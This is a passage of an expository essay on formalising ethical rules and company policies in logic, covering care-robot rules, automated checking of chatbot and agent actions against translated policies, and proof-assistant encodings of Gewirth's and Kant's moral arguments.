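Letting users set these scores partly answers the charge of paternalism, since a user who doesn't mind being seen in a T-shirt can raise its score. But the system calculates distress from the user's age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate. Each fuzzy rule assigns a level of distress (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8) to a combination of readings, and the final score is an average weighted by how well the readings fit each rule. If they fit a rule for medium distress to degree 0.3 and one for high distress to degree 0.4, the score is

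(0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8) / (0.3 + 0.4) ≈ 0.67.

Assadi and Inverardi chose fuzzy logic because they think true-or-false conditions are too crude for ethical terms. In their example, the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user if the user's distress score is above 0.6. But the robot must either open the curtains or not, so users who score 0.59 and 0.61 get opposite treatment. A fever could also raise a calm person's score.

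Townsend and colleagues' robot instead detects distress from speech and facial expressions. Two robots could therefore follow the same rule but open the curtains on different occasions. Townsend and colleagues point out that the choice of sensor can also create new duties, because a system that recognises emotions may have to tell the user that it is doing so.

Getir Yaman and colleagues' language treats whether someone is distressed as a question that always gets an immediate answer. A proof that the robot follows its rules assumes those answers are correct, so it does not show that the robot recognises distress.

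Calinescu and colleagues describe several unsolved difficulties. Consent may last for days or weeks, while a robot updates its model of its surroundings many times a second, so someone has to decide how often the robot should ask for it again. A user's personal or cultural preferences may become known only after the robot has moved in, and changing the rules then could invalidate what engineers proved earlier. Lawyers and ethicists may ask for things no robot can do, while engineers may overlook the nuances of a norm. The people involved may never agree on which value comes first. If they cannot find a workable combination of rules and capabilities, Calinescu and colleagues say they should cancel the robot, and count that as a success of the process.

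*Norm mining, identification, and detection* argues that nobody can write down every norm for a large and changing environment, and that agents should learn norms from behaviour they observe. However, people's usual behaviour is not always right.

### Can a list of exceptions ever be complete?

Some moral philosophers, called particularists, think that no list of rules and exceptions can capture what a sensible person would do. Jonathan Dancy argues that a fact that counts against an action in one situation may be irrelevant in another, or even count in favour of it. Being undressed, for instance, is a reason to keep the curtains closed only if somebody could see in. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully we write down our moral rules, cases will arise in which applying them mechanically strikes us as wrong. On this view, a good carer notices what matters in a situation without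 deriving it from a rule. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* reports a related doubt from the care ethicist Joan Tronto, who thinks general principles are too broad to justify particular acts of care.

One reply draws on Ross's theory, in which duties are prima facie: each counts for or against an action without settling what to do. The duty to keep a promise still counts when a duty to prevent harm outweighs it. A short list of duties can therefore apply to endless situations without a list of exceptions. Dancy would deny that any duty always counts in the same direction. For a robot, the more practical problem is that Ross leaves the weighing to human judgement. Townsend and colleagues deliberately do not rank their principles either. The people who write the rules weigh the principles in advance, so the robot has only their verdicts on the situations they considered.

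Another reply comes from default reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until a stronger reason defeats it. The philosopher John Horty developed a logic of this kind. A new reason can overturn a conclusion without anyone rewriting the rule behind it, so the list of exceptions never has to be complete. Horty doubts that anyone could write a moral rule with all its exceptions built in: "No satisfactory rule of this form has ever been displayed". Townsend and colleagues agree, and cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. This concedes much of the particularists' case, and Horty and the philosopher Richard Holton describe themselves as "principled particularists".

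Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a moral principle can be complete if it includes a general condition that no other relevant reason defeats it. Holton uses a similar clause, which amounts to "That's it!" and means that nothing else matters. No sensor can check whether such a condition holds, though people can often judge it. Treating unknown facts as false, as Prolog does, is a crude substitute because it assumes that anything the robot has not recorded does not exist.

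The objection is weaker against a robot with few tasks, because it will meet fewer unforeseen situations than a human carer does, but it will still meet some. For example, a user who is undressed and stuck in a chair might calmly ask the robot to open the curtains so that a neighbour will see that they need help. The robot would explain that it cannot open the curtains while the user is undressed.

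## Translating company policies into logic for chatbots and agents

A company's refund policy usually exists long before anyone wants a computer to apply it, unlike the curtain rule, which was written for a robot. The policy may also run to hundreds of pages. Many companies now let chatbots answer questions about such policies, and a chatbot that wrongly promises a refund can expose its company to legal claims.

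Amazon Web Services offers Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with a logical version of a company's policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and another version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, reports detailed results.

### From a policy document to rules

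In the first stage, a language model splits the document into passages, picks out statements it can formalise, and translates them into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for SMT solvers. If a rule has a syntax error, the model gets the error message and rewrites the rule. Because the model works passage by passage, it may give the same thing different names, so software groups variables with similar meanings and merges each group into one variable. For a 274-page document, this produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

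People who know the policy can then correct the rules, though this step is optional. The service warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules, and shows them each rule in English, using fixed templates because a language model might describe a rule wrongly. Users can also supply questions with known answers, or they can have the solver generate test cases from the rules and then judge whether each outcome is the intended one.

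Here is a two-sentence refund policy, simplified from an airline's:

- If the airline cancels your flight, you are entitled to a refund.
- If your flight operated and you did not travel, you are not entitled to a refund.

Let c mean that the airline cancelled the flight, o that the flight operated, t that the passenger travelled, and r that the passenger is entitled to a refund. The rule set M consists of c → r and o ∧ ¬t → ¬r.

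### Checking a chatbot's answer

In the second stage, a language model translates each question and answer into a premise P, which states the customer's situation, and a conclusion C, which states what the chatbot claimed. Suppose the chatbot tells three customers that they can have a refund:

| Customer's situation | P | C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline cancelled the flight | c | r | Valid |
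| The customer overslept and missed the flight | o ∧ ¬t | r | Invalid |
| The customer travelled, but the flight left two hours late | o ∧ t | r | Undecided |

An answer is valid if C follows from M and P. The solver checks this by looking for a case where M and P are true but C is false. For the first customer, c and c → r imply r, so no such case exists and the answer is valid. An answer is invalid if M and P rule C out. For the second customer, the rules imply ¬r, which contradicts the chatbot's answer. Neither rule covers the third customer, so the solver returns one scenario with a refund and one without.

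The solver also checks that P is compatible with M, since an approval would otherwise be vacuous. This check exposed an error in the translation of Ryanair's refund policy. The policy begins with a broad statement that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but later lists exceptions, including one for passengers who were denied boarding. The language model translated both statements as rules without exceptions. Together, these rules imply that no passenger is ever denied boarding on a flight that operates. When a question described such a passenger, the service reported the situation as impossible and returned the two conflicting rules. A person then has to write the exception into the general rule, as the group did with the curtains.

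A language model may also mistranslate the question or the answer. The service therefore has three language models translate each exchange and uses the solver to compare the results, so formulas that look different still count as agreeing if they mean the same thing. By default, all three must agree, or the service reports the translation as ambiguous.

An and colleagues give a harder example about a park with a $50 admission fee. The fee falls by a quarter in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors may pay up to half the resulting fee with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar and come in packs of five, but the senior discount then shrinks to 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense". A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 is not enough for a low-season visit. Claude Opus 4.1, acting as a judge, accepted this answer, but the solver found a way to pay:

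1. The fee is $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125.
2. The visitor covers $15 of this with credits that cost $9, and pays the other $23.125 in cash, which makes $32.125.
3. With the tax, the visit costs $32.125 × 1.1 = $35.34.

The solver's arithmetic is right, but the verdict depends on the meaning given to "final expense" in the translation. If the tax applied to the admission fee instead of to what the visitor spends, the cheapest visit would cost $35.75 and the chatbot's answer would be correct.

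### What "over 99% soundness" measures

In logic, a proof system is sound if it proves only what follows from the premises. An and colleagues use the word for a measured rate:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions).

The test used 563 answers to questions about policy documents, of which 377 were valid. Most of the others had been made by altering valid answers, for example by removing a condition. The service checked each answer three times, using rules that nobody had corrected by hand. It approved an invalid answer in 10 of the 1,689 decisions, a soundness of 99.4%.

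The service also approved only 169 of the 1,131 decisions on valid answers. In the other 962, or 85%, it either wrongly called the answer invalid or reached no verdict.

A checker that approves very few answers will score well on this measure, even if it can't tell good answers from bad. About a third of the test answers were bad, so a program that approved a random 2% of answers would wrongly approve about 0.7% and reach 99.3% soundness. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention and needs to be read alongside recall, the share of valid answers approved. They chose it because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. A company can also send an unapproved answer back to the chatbot for revision or pass the question to staff.

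A person who has just received an approval needs to know how often approvals are right. In this test 94.4% were, so about one in 18 was wrong. Judging the answers directly with three calls to a language model, without logic, approved more than twice as many valid answers, and 92.4% of its approvals were right. Translating into logic therefore made each approval only slightly more reliable on this test, but it also lets a person inspect the rules and scenarios behind each verdict.

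The solver applies its rules exactly, so wrong approvals come mainly from translation errors. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169.

In a test with 62 statements and answers about Ryanair's policy, several hours of correcting the rules by hand reduced wrong approvals from two to none and raised correct approvals from 11 to 20, out of a possible 44. Only 18 of the answers should have been rejected, too few to show that wrong approvals are rare. Some corrections required deciding what the policy means. The policy says that a passenger "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but not whether this includes passengers who waited and then took the flight. The airline should make that decision rather than leave it to a language model.

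### Rules for agents that call tools

Besides answering questions, an agent can book flights or update medical records by calling tools, which are software functions with names and arguments. A call to book a flight with two bags already reaches the checker in a structured form, so only the policy has to be translated from prose.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate an agent's instructions and policy documents into Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. Policy-as-code means that a separate program enforces these rules, so the agent's compliance does not depend on the language model obeying its instructions. The translation has four steps:

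1. Software reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and produces a vocabulary of actions and arguments.
2. A language model writes Cedar rules in that vocabulary.
3. Cedar's own tools check the grammar and look for rules that contradict each other or have no effect.
4. Another language model judges whether the rules match the original text, and its criticism goes back to the first model for another attempt.

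Mondl and colleagues tested automatic translation on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that use medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so a team led by Yining Hong had earlier written one with 88 rules and programmed 23 of them by hand. Mondl's team automatically translated the full policy into Cedar rules and added some rules taken from the earlier team's software. They then replayed recorded agent runs to see which actions the rules would block.

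Even where Hong's team had already enforced its 23 rules, the Cedar rules blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks. Most of the runs they allowed only looked up information. The Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their translation covers more of the policy than the 23 hand-written rules. It probably does, but a high rate of blocking does not show that the translation is accurate, because a mistranslated rule that forbids too much could block as many runs as a faithful rule that agents often break. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before it changes a record. Both are sensible, but in a replay the agent cannot respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation. To find out how many of the 88 rules the Cedar code expresses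 correctly, someone would have to compare the two.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog, a logic language developed for searching databases. One of their rules for an airline's booking agent, with shorter names, is:

Deny(a) :- BooksFlight(a), Bags(a) > 0, not UserRequestedBags.

The sign ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". The rule blocks a booking that includes bags unless the customer asked for them. Like Prolog, Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so a booking with bags fails if the system has no record of the customer asking for them. Unlike Cedar, which evaluates each request on its own, Palumbo's system has rules that can refer to its record of earlier messages and actions.

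They tested it on τ²-Bench, where agents handle simulated customers of an airline and a shop under policies hundreds of lines long. Three language models attempted each of 164 tasks four times, with and without the Datalog rules. The rules raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, although one of the models did slightly worse on the airline tasks. Most of the gain came from tasks where the rules blocked at least one action, and the agent could use the explanation to correct its mistake.

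These figures are also indirect evidence about translation, because a set of rules can help agents succeed without matching the policy exactly. For example, an agent must get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a reservation. The Datalog rule accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the earlier conversation that led to the action, without linking it to a particular reservation. If a customer agreed to a new seat on one booking, the rule therefore treats that as confirmation for cancelling another.

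Palumbo and colleagues prove that their system never executes an action the rules deny, provided every relevant action passes through the checker and the checker's record of events is accurate. They say translation by a language model has no such guarantee. It may omit a clause, add a rule the text doesn't support, or get a condition wrong.

### Testing whether the rules match the text

The simplest test of a translation is to trace it clause by clause. Palumbo and colleagues trace in both directions, checking that every requirement in the text has a rule and that every rule has text to justify it. Mondl and colleagues label each Cedar rule with the clause it came from. Tracing is good at finding missing clauses and invented rules, but a rule can be traced to the right clause and still misstate it. In the Ryanair policy, each of the two conflicting rules came from a real sentence, and the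 mistake was in how the rules were combined. A reviewer who misreads a clause the same way the translator did will approve the faulty rule.

Back-translation tests the meaning more directly. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applies it to 227 rules from Texas law, 150 about traffic and 77 about hunting, fishing and wildlife. A language model translates a rule into a formula. A model then translates the formula back into English in a fresh session, without access to the original. In another fresh session, a model translates that English into a second formula, and an SMT solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

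Before any repairs, the formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. Exceptions caused some of the failures that remained after repair. The model that wrote the English restated an exception as a separate rule, and the next translation reversed its meaning.

A misreading in the first translation can pass this test even if every later step is perfect. Suppose a policy says, "If your flight is at least five hours late and you do not travel, you are entitled to a refund." The first translation drops the second condition and gives "delay ≥ 5 → r". The back-translation accurately renders this formula as "Passengers whose flight is at least five hours late are entitled to a refund." The last step turns that sentence into the same formula, so the solver finds the two formulas equivalent. It never compares either one with the original policy. Amrollahi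 and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses an omission that appears in both formulas. LeanSide, the tool for students' proofs, did better here by showing the back-translation to the person who wrote the original.

The first formula may be correct even if it fails the test. One team member judged 25 of the formulas without knowing the solver's results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had small errors. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the later translations often cause the mismatch. Amrollahi and colleagues also had language models find and repair the faulty step, which raised the share of equivalent formulas to between 79% and 95%. Because the repairs continue until the formulas agree, the new share doesn't measure how many are faithful.

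Many developers instead ask a language model to judge the translation, which can detect errors that a grammar check cannot. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95.8% of a model's translations of requirements for robots were well formed, but only 77.8% had the right meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and cites a benchmark where only 25% to 34% of translations into a planning language kept the meaning. It also rates the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain, since each rests on one or two narrow studies.

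A judge may make the same mistakes as the translator. Mondl and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write rules and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge them. Two models trained on similar text may both treat a tax on the "final expense" as applying to what the visitor spends, and their agreement would be no evidence that the park meant this. The three translations in Amazon's service have the same weakness. Checking for agreement catches random slips well, because independent translators rarely make the same one, but it is much less useful against an ambiguity that most readers resolve in the same way without noticing.

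### Mutual entailment

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) states that in a perfect translation, the natural-language policy and its formal version would entail each other. For an agent, this means that in every situation it can reach, the formal version permits an action exactly when the natural-language policy does.

A solver can check whether two formulas entail each other, but the written policy N is not a formula. Someone must first translate it into one, and the check was supposed to test whether such a translation is accurate. A person or a language model can compare N directly with the formula P, but either can misread N. The criterion also assumes that N gives a definite answer in every situation. A policy against sharing "sensitive" data does not do so until someone decides which data count as sensitive, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats choosing such definitions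 as a research problem in its own right.

One response is to require entailment in only one direction. Acar and Goldweber (2026) point out in *Safe Autoformalization* that a company enforcing a rule mainly needs a sufficient formula, so that everything the formula permits complies with the text. A customer relying on the company's promise needs a necessary formula, one that follows from the text.

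Their example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". Language models proposed several formulas, including these three:

- **Strict:** the two computers verify each other's identity, and the request carries a signed token that authorises payments.
- **Medium:** the two computers verify each other's identity.
- **Loose:** the request carries any valid credentials, such as a password-like key.

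A solver can order these formulas from strictest to loosest, since each entails the next. To find the loosest sufficient formula, the method starts with a strict one that is sufficient and asks a language model about the extra cases that the next formula would allow. Here the question is whether a request still counts as authenticated if the computers have verified each other but there is no payment token. If the service handles credit cards under an industry standard that requires proof of authorisation for payments, the answer is no and the search stops at the strict formula. The model's answer lets violations through only if it is a wrong yes, since a wrong no just makes the rule stricter than necessary.

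Experts reviewed 20 cases from security rules for Amazon's cloud services, and the method always chose a sufficient or necessary formula as required. Choosing the formula that most translations agreed on was unsafe in 25% of the cases, which is direct evidence that translations can agree on a misreading. When the same language model judged each formula as a whole, without the ordering, its choices were also unsafe in 25% of the cases, and it rejected every formula in another 30%. Models therefore seem to answer narrow questions about specific cases more accurately than a general question about whether a formula matches a sentence, although the model still has to know what "authenticated" means. Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices among 152 further statements, but there may have been more, because they inspected only the cases that another language model had flagged.

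### Conditions left to people

A 2010 project handled such terms differently. Henry DeYoung, Deepak Garg, Limin Jia, Dilsun Kaynar and Anupam Datta translated all 84 clauses on disclosures in the HIPAA Privacy Rule into logic by hand. HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, is the main American law on the privacy of health records.

Some of these clauses depend on what a person believed. For example, a hospital may disclose a patient's information if it believes in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat to someone's safety, and if the recipient is reasonably able to prevent the threat. DeYoung and colleagues gave such conditions their own predicates but did not try to define those predicates over data.

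In 2011 Garg, Jia and Datta published an algorithm that checks a hospital's records of disclosures against the formulas. It treats each condition as true, false or unknown. Suppose a hospital has told the police about a patient's threat against a neighbour. The records identify the sender, the recipient and the patient, so the algorithm evaluates those conditions and removes them from the formula. It returns the remaining conditions, which are roughly that the hospital believed in good faith that the disclosure was necessary and that the police were able to prevent the harm. After an auditor investigates and adds the findings to the records, the algorithm runs again.

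The computer could check about 80% of the basic conditions in the 84 clauses and left the rest to people. The share of disclosures it could settle may differ, because a clause usually combines several conditions, and a single unknown one can leave the result undecided. Garg, Jia and Datta tested the algorithm on simulated records, not real hospital records.

Amazon's service also leaves an answer undecided when the rules don't settle it or the translations disagree, whereas the HIPAA team marked in advance the conditions that need human judgement. A language model that translates a policy may turn "in good faith" into an ordinary true-or-false variable, and the second stage will then fill it in from whatever the customer says. While the agent is working, Palumbo's system can instead ask a language model to judge a condition, such as whether a message reveals why someone is unavailable for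 a meeting. Palumbo and colleagues warn that such judgements are probabilistic, even though the rule that uses them is exact.

An auditor also has more time than an agent. A HIPAA audit takes place after the disclosure, so the auditor can interview the nurse who called the police. An agent needs a verdict before it acts, and if it has to wait for a person every time a rule mentions good faith, the company saves little by using it.

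## Gewirth's moral argument checked by a proof assistant

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American moral philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to prove a norm, the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires people to respect the freedom and well-being of those their actions affect, as well as their own. He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept this principle to avoid self-contradiction. An airline's refund policy doesn't need to be proved right before someone translates it into logic, because it applies to the airline once the airline adopts it.

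If Gewirth's argument works, it should apply to a rational machine too. András Kornai suggested in 2014 that it could limit the danger from very capable AI, and asked for a version that a computer could check. By 2023, David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller had checked the argument in the proof assistant Isabelle. In *Safety without alignment* (2023), Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori add that as AI systems develop, they may lose the values people train into them but will only get better at reasoning, and conclude that safety should rest on reasoning.

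### From acting for a purpose to respecting others

Suppose Maria is walking to a shop to buy bread. Gewirth asks what she must accept from her own point of view:

1. I act voluntarily for a purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
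6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent with purposes has the same right.

In Gewirth's own summary, which Toddington quotes, agents first judge their freedom and well-being to be good, then claim a right to them, and finally have to claim that right on the ground that they are agents. Gewirth called the method "dialectically necessary". Each line of the argument describes what Maria is committed to as an agent. The argument is meant to show only that she must think buying bread is good while she is doing it, not that it really is good.

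The hardest step is the move from a necessary good to a right. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2019), a course handout, presents it as a proof by contradiction. Suppose Maria denies that other people ought to refrain from interfering. Then they may interfere, and it is permissible that she lack freedom and well-being, which contradicts her earlier acceptance that she must have them.

### Why ordinary deontic logic was not enough

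Standard deontic logic has an operator O, where Op means that p ought to be the case. One of its axioms rules out having both Op and O¬p. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that this logic goes wrong when someone neglects a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives his four sentences with their usual translations:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: Og.
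2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O¬t.
4. Jones does not go: ¬g.

The four sentences are compatible in English. In the logic, however, sentences 1 and 2 imply Ot (Jones ought to tell his neighbours), while sentences 3 and 4 imply O¬t (he ought not to tell them). Everything follows from a contradiction, so a machine that reasoned this way could prove that Jones has any obligation, including one to harm his neighbours.

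Other translations fail differently: they make a sentence redundant even though it adds information in English. If sentence 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, because an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from Jones's duty to go.

In 2002 José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a logic that avoids this. It treats a conditional duty as a single unit, O(t | g), meaning that t ought to be the case given g. An unconditional duty follows only once the condition is settled. The logic also separates ideal obligations, which take into account everything people could have decided to do, from actual ones, which take their decisions as fixed. In the example, once Jones has decided to stay at home, he ideally ought to go and tell his neighbours, but actually ought not to tell them. These duties use different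 operators, so they do not contradict each other.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* objects that Jones cannot obey both duties, and that it is unclear which should guide him. Thomason claims that no one has definitively solved the paradox because it combines several separate problems.

Gewirth's argument contains no neglected duties, but a machine that applied his principle would soon have to handle cases where someone had already violated another person's rights. The standard logic cannot express the argument's references to "I", to "any purpose" and to what an agent must accept.

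### The encoding in Isabelle

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) built Carmo and Jones's logic inside the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which can express claims about every purpose or property as well as every individual. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents this approach as a general method for hosting many logics for norms in one proof assistant.

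Fuenmayor and Benzmüller handle the word "I" with an idea from the philosopher David Kaplan. They evaluate each sentence in a context, which consists of a speaker and a possible world (a complete way things could be). A sentence is valid if it is true in every context in which someone could utter it. "I am speaking" is valid, even though the speaker could have kept quiet. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call such truths a priori and use them to represent what an agent must accept.

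A person is an agent if they act for some purpose. A person has a right to something if, ideally, nobody ought to interfere with their having it. The remaining symbols get their meaning only from these premises:

| Name | Premise | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Whoever acts for a purpose regards it as good | Gewirth |
| Means | Whatever someone needs for a good purpose is also good for them | Gewirth |
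| Needs | Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Gewirth |
| Essential agency | Whoever is an agent is an agent in every context | Added |
| Contingency | Anyone could have freedom and well-being, and anyone could lack them | Added |
| Seeking the good | If something is possible, it ought to be so, given that it is a priori good for someone | Added |
| Ought to can | If something ought to be so, it ought to remain possible | Sharpened |
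| Interference | Someone interferes with something exactly when it is no longer possible | Added |

The "ought to can" premise strengthens Kant's principle that people can have a duty only to do what is possible. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) point out in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* that their version is closer to Gewirth's own words. They list finding the missing premises as one of the benefits of using a computer, and say they are not defending Gewirth's theory.

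Isabelle first confirmed a weak theorem, that every agent must accept "I have a right to my freedom and well-being". In April 2019 Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a stronger one, that every agent must accept "every agent has a right to freedom and well-being". A standard laptop checks the proof in under a second.

They also used Nitpick, a program that searches for small models, to check that the premises are consistent. It found a model with one individual, one context and two possible worlds. One model is enough to prove consistency, but a model with only one individual doesn't cover cases where people's freedoms conflict.

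### A right to the opposite

The premises are consistent, but they prove too much. They also imply that everyone has a right to *lack* freedom and well-being. The trouble comes from the premise about seeking the good:

1. In this version of Carmo and Jones's logic, the duty O(φ | σ) can exist only if φ and σ can be true together. *Theory CJDDLplus*, the file that defines the logic, includes a proof of this.
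2. In the premise, σ is "φ is a priori good for this person". An a priori claim holds in every world or in none, so if σ can be true, it is true.
3. The premise asserts the duty for every possible φ. Every possible state of affairs is therefore good for everyone.
4. Lacking freedom and well-being is possible, by the contingency premise. So it is good for everyone, and it ought to be so.
5. By the "ought to can" premise, it ought to remain possible, so nobody ought to interfere with it. By definition, that is a right.

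None of this depends on anyone acting for a purpose, so an individual who never acts would also have these rights. The published proof in *Theory GewirthArgument* uses the same shortcut. It establishes that the agent's purpose is good but never uses that result. Where the proof requires something good, that comes from the premise about seeking the good.

Standard deontic logic would have exposed the problem immediately, because it doesn't allow both a duty to have freedom and a duty to lack it. Carmo and Jones's logic allows duties to conflict, so Nitpick could still find a model.

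The fault lies in the translation, not in Gewirth's reasoning. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the premise as meaning that a priori good purposes ought to be realised, but their formula makes the goodness the condition of a conditional duty, and such a duty presupposes that its condition can hold. It is enough to move the goodness outside the duty, so that if something is both possible and a priori good for someone, it ought to be so.

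With that change, the proof follows Gewirth's argument. An agent acts for some purpose in every context, regards that purpose as good, and needs freedom and well-being to achieve it. Freedom and well-being are therefore good for the agent in every context, which makes them a priori good, and the remaining steps follow. The repaired premises have a model with one agent and two possible worlds. The agent has freedom and well-being in one world and lacks them in the other, which is worse. In this model, the agent has a right to freedom and well-being but no right to lack them.

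### Kant's test for particular maxims

Gewirth's derivation ends with a general principle, whereas *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) starts with one and applies it to particular actions. The principle is Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which allows people to act only on maxims that they could will everyone to act on. A maxim has three parts: a circumstance C, an act A and a goal G. An example is "When I am short of money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money." If everyone did this, lenders would stop lending and the promise would no longer bring in any money.

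Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a maxim is wrong if it would defeat its own goal once everyone acted on it. A test that forbade only acts that would become impossible if everyone did them would allow killing, because people could still kill. Singh added Korsgaard's principle to Carmo and Jones's logic as an axiom, in about 100 lines of Isabelle.

Before each test, a person has to supply three things:

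- **The maxim.** Someone must decide which circumstances are morally relevant. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" would pass, because too few people are called John Doe to destroy anyone's trust.
- **Definitions.** In Singh's encoding, the goal of a lie requires somebody to believe it, while the goal of a joke does not.
- **Facts about the world.** To condemn lying, Singh assumes that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody will believe it.

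The result of Kant's test can depend on which maxim is tested. Critics of Kant say that his test forbids a man to marry a man, since there would be no children if all men did so. Singh reports the usual reply, that the man's real maxim is to marry the person he loves, which everyone can adopt. Singh calls translating real situations into maxims an open problem, and gives the example of a military drone that must decide whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital.

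Singh reports that the system forbids lying and permits joking. It also permits lying to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim, if the murderer hides his intentions. But because of a misplaced "not", the published proof that lying is wrong uses neither the definition of a lie nor the assumption about trust.

Singh wanted to exclude maxims whose circumstances (C) already contain the act (A) or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast". A maxim should count as well formed if C does not imply A in every possible world w, or ¬∀w(C → A). Singh's definition has ∀w¬(C → A), and treats the goal in the same way. That requires C → A to be false in every world, so a maxim is well formed only if its circumstances hold in every possible world and the person never performs the act.

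The test then forbids every well-formed maxim, including those about joking. The axiom forbids any maxim for which "If everyone acted on this maxim, it would defeat its goal" is true, and that conditional is true whenever nobody could be acting on the maxim. If "permissible" excludes "forbidden", the separate proof that joking is permissible must therefore be vacuous, because no maxim can satisfy all of the proof's assumptions.

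Singh had used Nitpick to confirm that the axiom was consistent with the logic. The system also passed all eight of Singh's tests of faithfulness to Kantian philosophy, while an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two. But three of the tests require the system to forbid some kind of act, and a rule that forbids everything will pass those.

### Does needing freedom give anyone a right to it?

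With the repair, the proof of Gewirth's principle is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. Isabelle cannot check whether the premises are true. Gewirth insisted, in reply to critics, that agents must claim rights to freedom and well-being "on pain of contradiction". His argument has not persuaded most philosophers, and many object to the step from a necessary good to a right.

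E. M. Adams objected that Gewirth offers no analysis of "necessary good" and "right" that shows how one follows from the other. In 1981 Alasdair MacIntyre argued that needing something is different from being entitled to it, and that claims to rights make sense only in societies with rules that recognise them. Deryck Beyleveld, a legal philosopher who defended Gewirth in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), replies that the argument infers what agents must *claim* from what they must regard as necessary, and never infers a right from a need. On his account, agents must make this claim whether or not their society has such rules.

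Bernard Williams raised a different objection in 1985. Maria can want people to leave her alone without believing that they have a duty to. The handout's proof assumes that if she denies the duty, she must grant permission to interfere. Williams thought she could decline to make any rule for other people, whether forbidding interference or permitting it. Deontic logic usually excludes this option, because it defines "may" as "has no duty not to".

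Beyleveld answers that Maria cannot stay neutral. She needs freedom and well-being for everything she wants, so she must think that she ought to defend them against interference, and she cannot consistently think this while accepting that others may interfere. This shows that she must oppose interference, but perhaps not that anyone else has a duty not to interfere. Goalkeepers can think that they ought to try to stop every shot without thinking that strikers ought not to shoot. Maria's reason is stronger than a goalkeeper's, because goalkeepers can give up football but nobody can give up freedom and still act. It remains unclear why a stronger reason for Maria should create a duty for someone else.

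The formal version makes the disputed step easy to find. The premise about seeking the good moves from what is good *for a particular person* to an "ought" that isn't tied to any particular person. Someone who agrees with Williams can accept the logic and all of Gewirth's stated premises, and still avoid the conclusion by rejecting this one.

Extending the right to everyone raises another difficulty. An agent might claim the right because of its superior intelligence and deny it to less intelligent agents, which would be a problem for a principle meant to restrain advanced AI. Gewirth's defenders reply that such an agent would still need freedom if it were less intelligent, and so would still have to claim the right. Its ground for the claim must therefore be that it is an agent. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the disputed step from needing freedom to claiming a right to it.

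Beyleveld has also offered an argument that avoids that step. It assumes only that agents must value their freedom and well-being as necessary goods, and adds the widely accepted belief that all humans are equal in dignity and rights. Beyleveld argues that anyone who accepts both must interpret human rights in line with Gewirth's principle. This argument is easier to accept, but it no longer binds a machine that doesn't already accept human rights.

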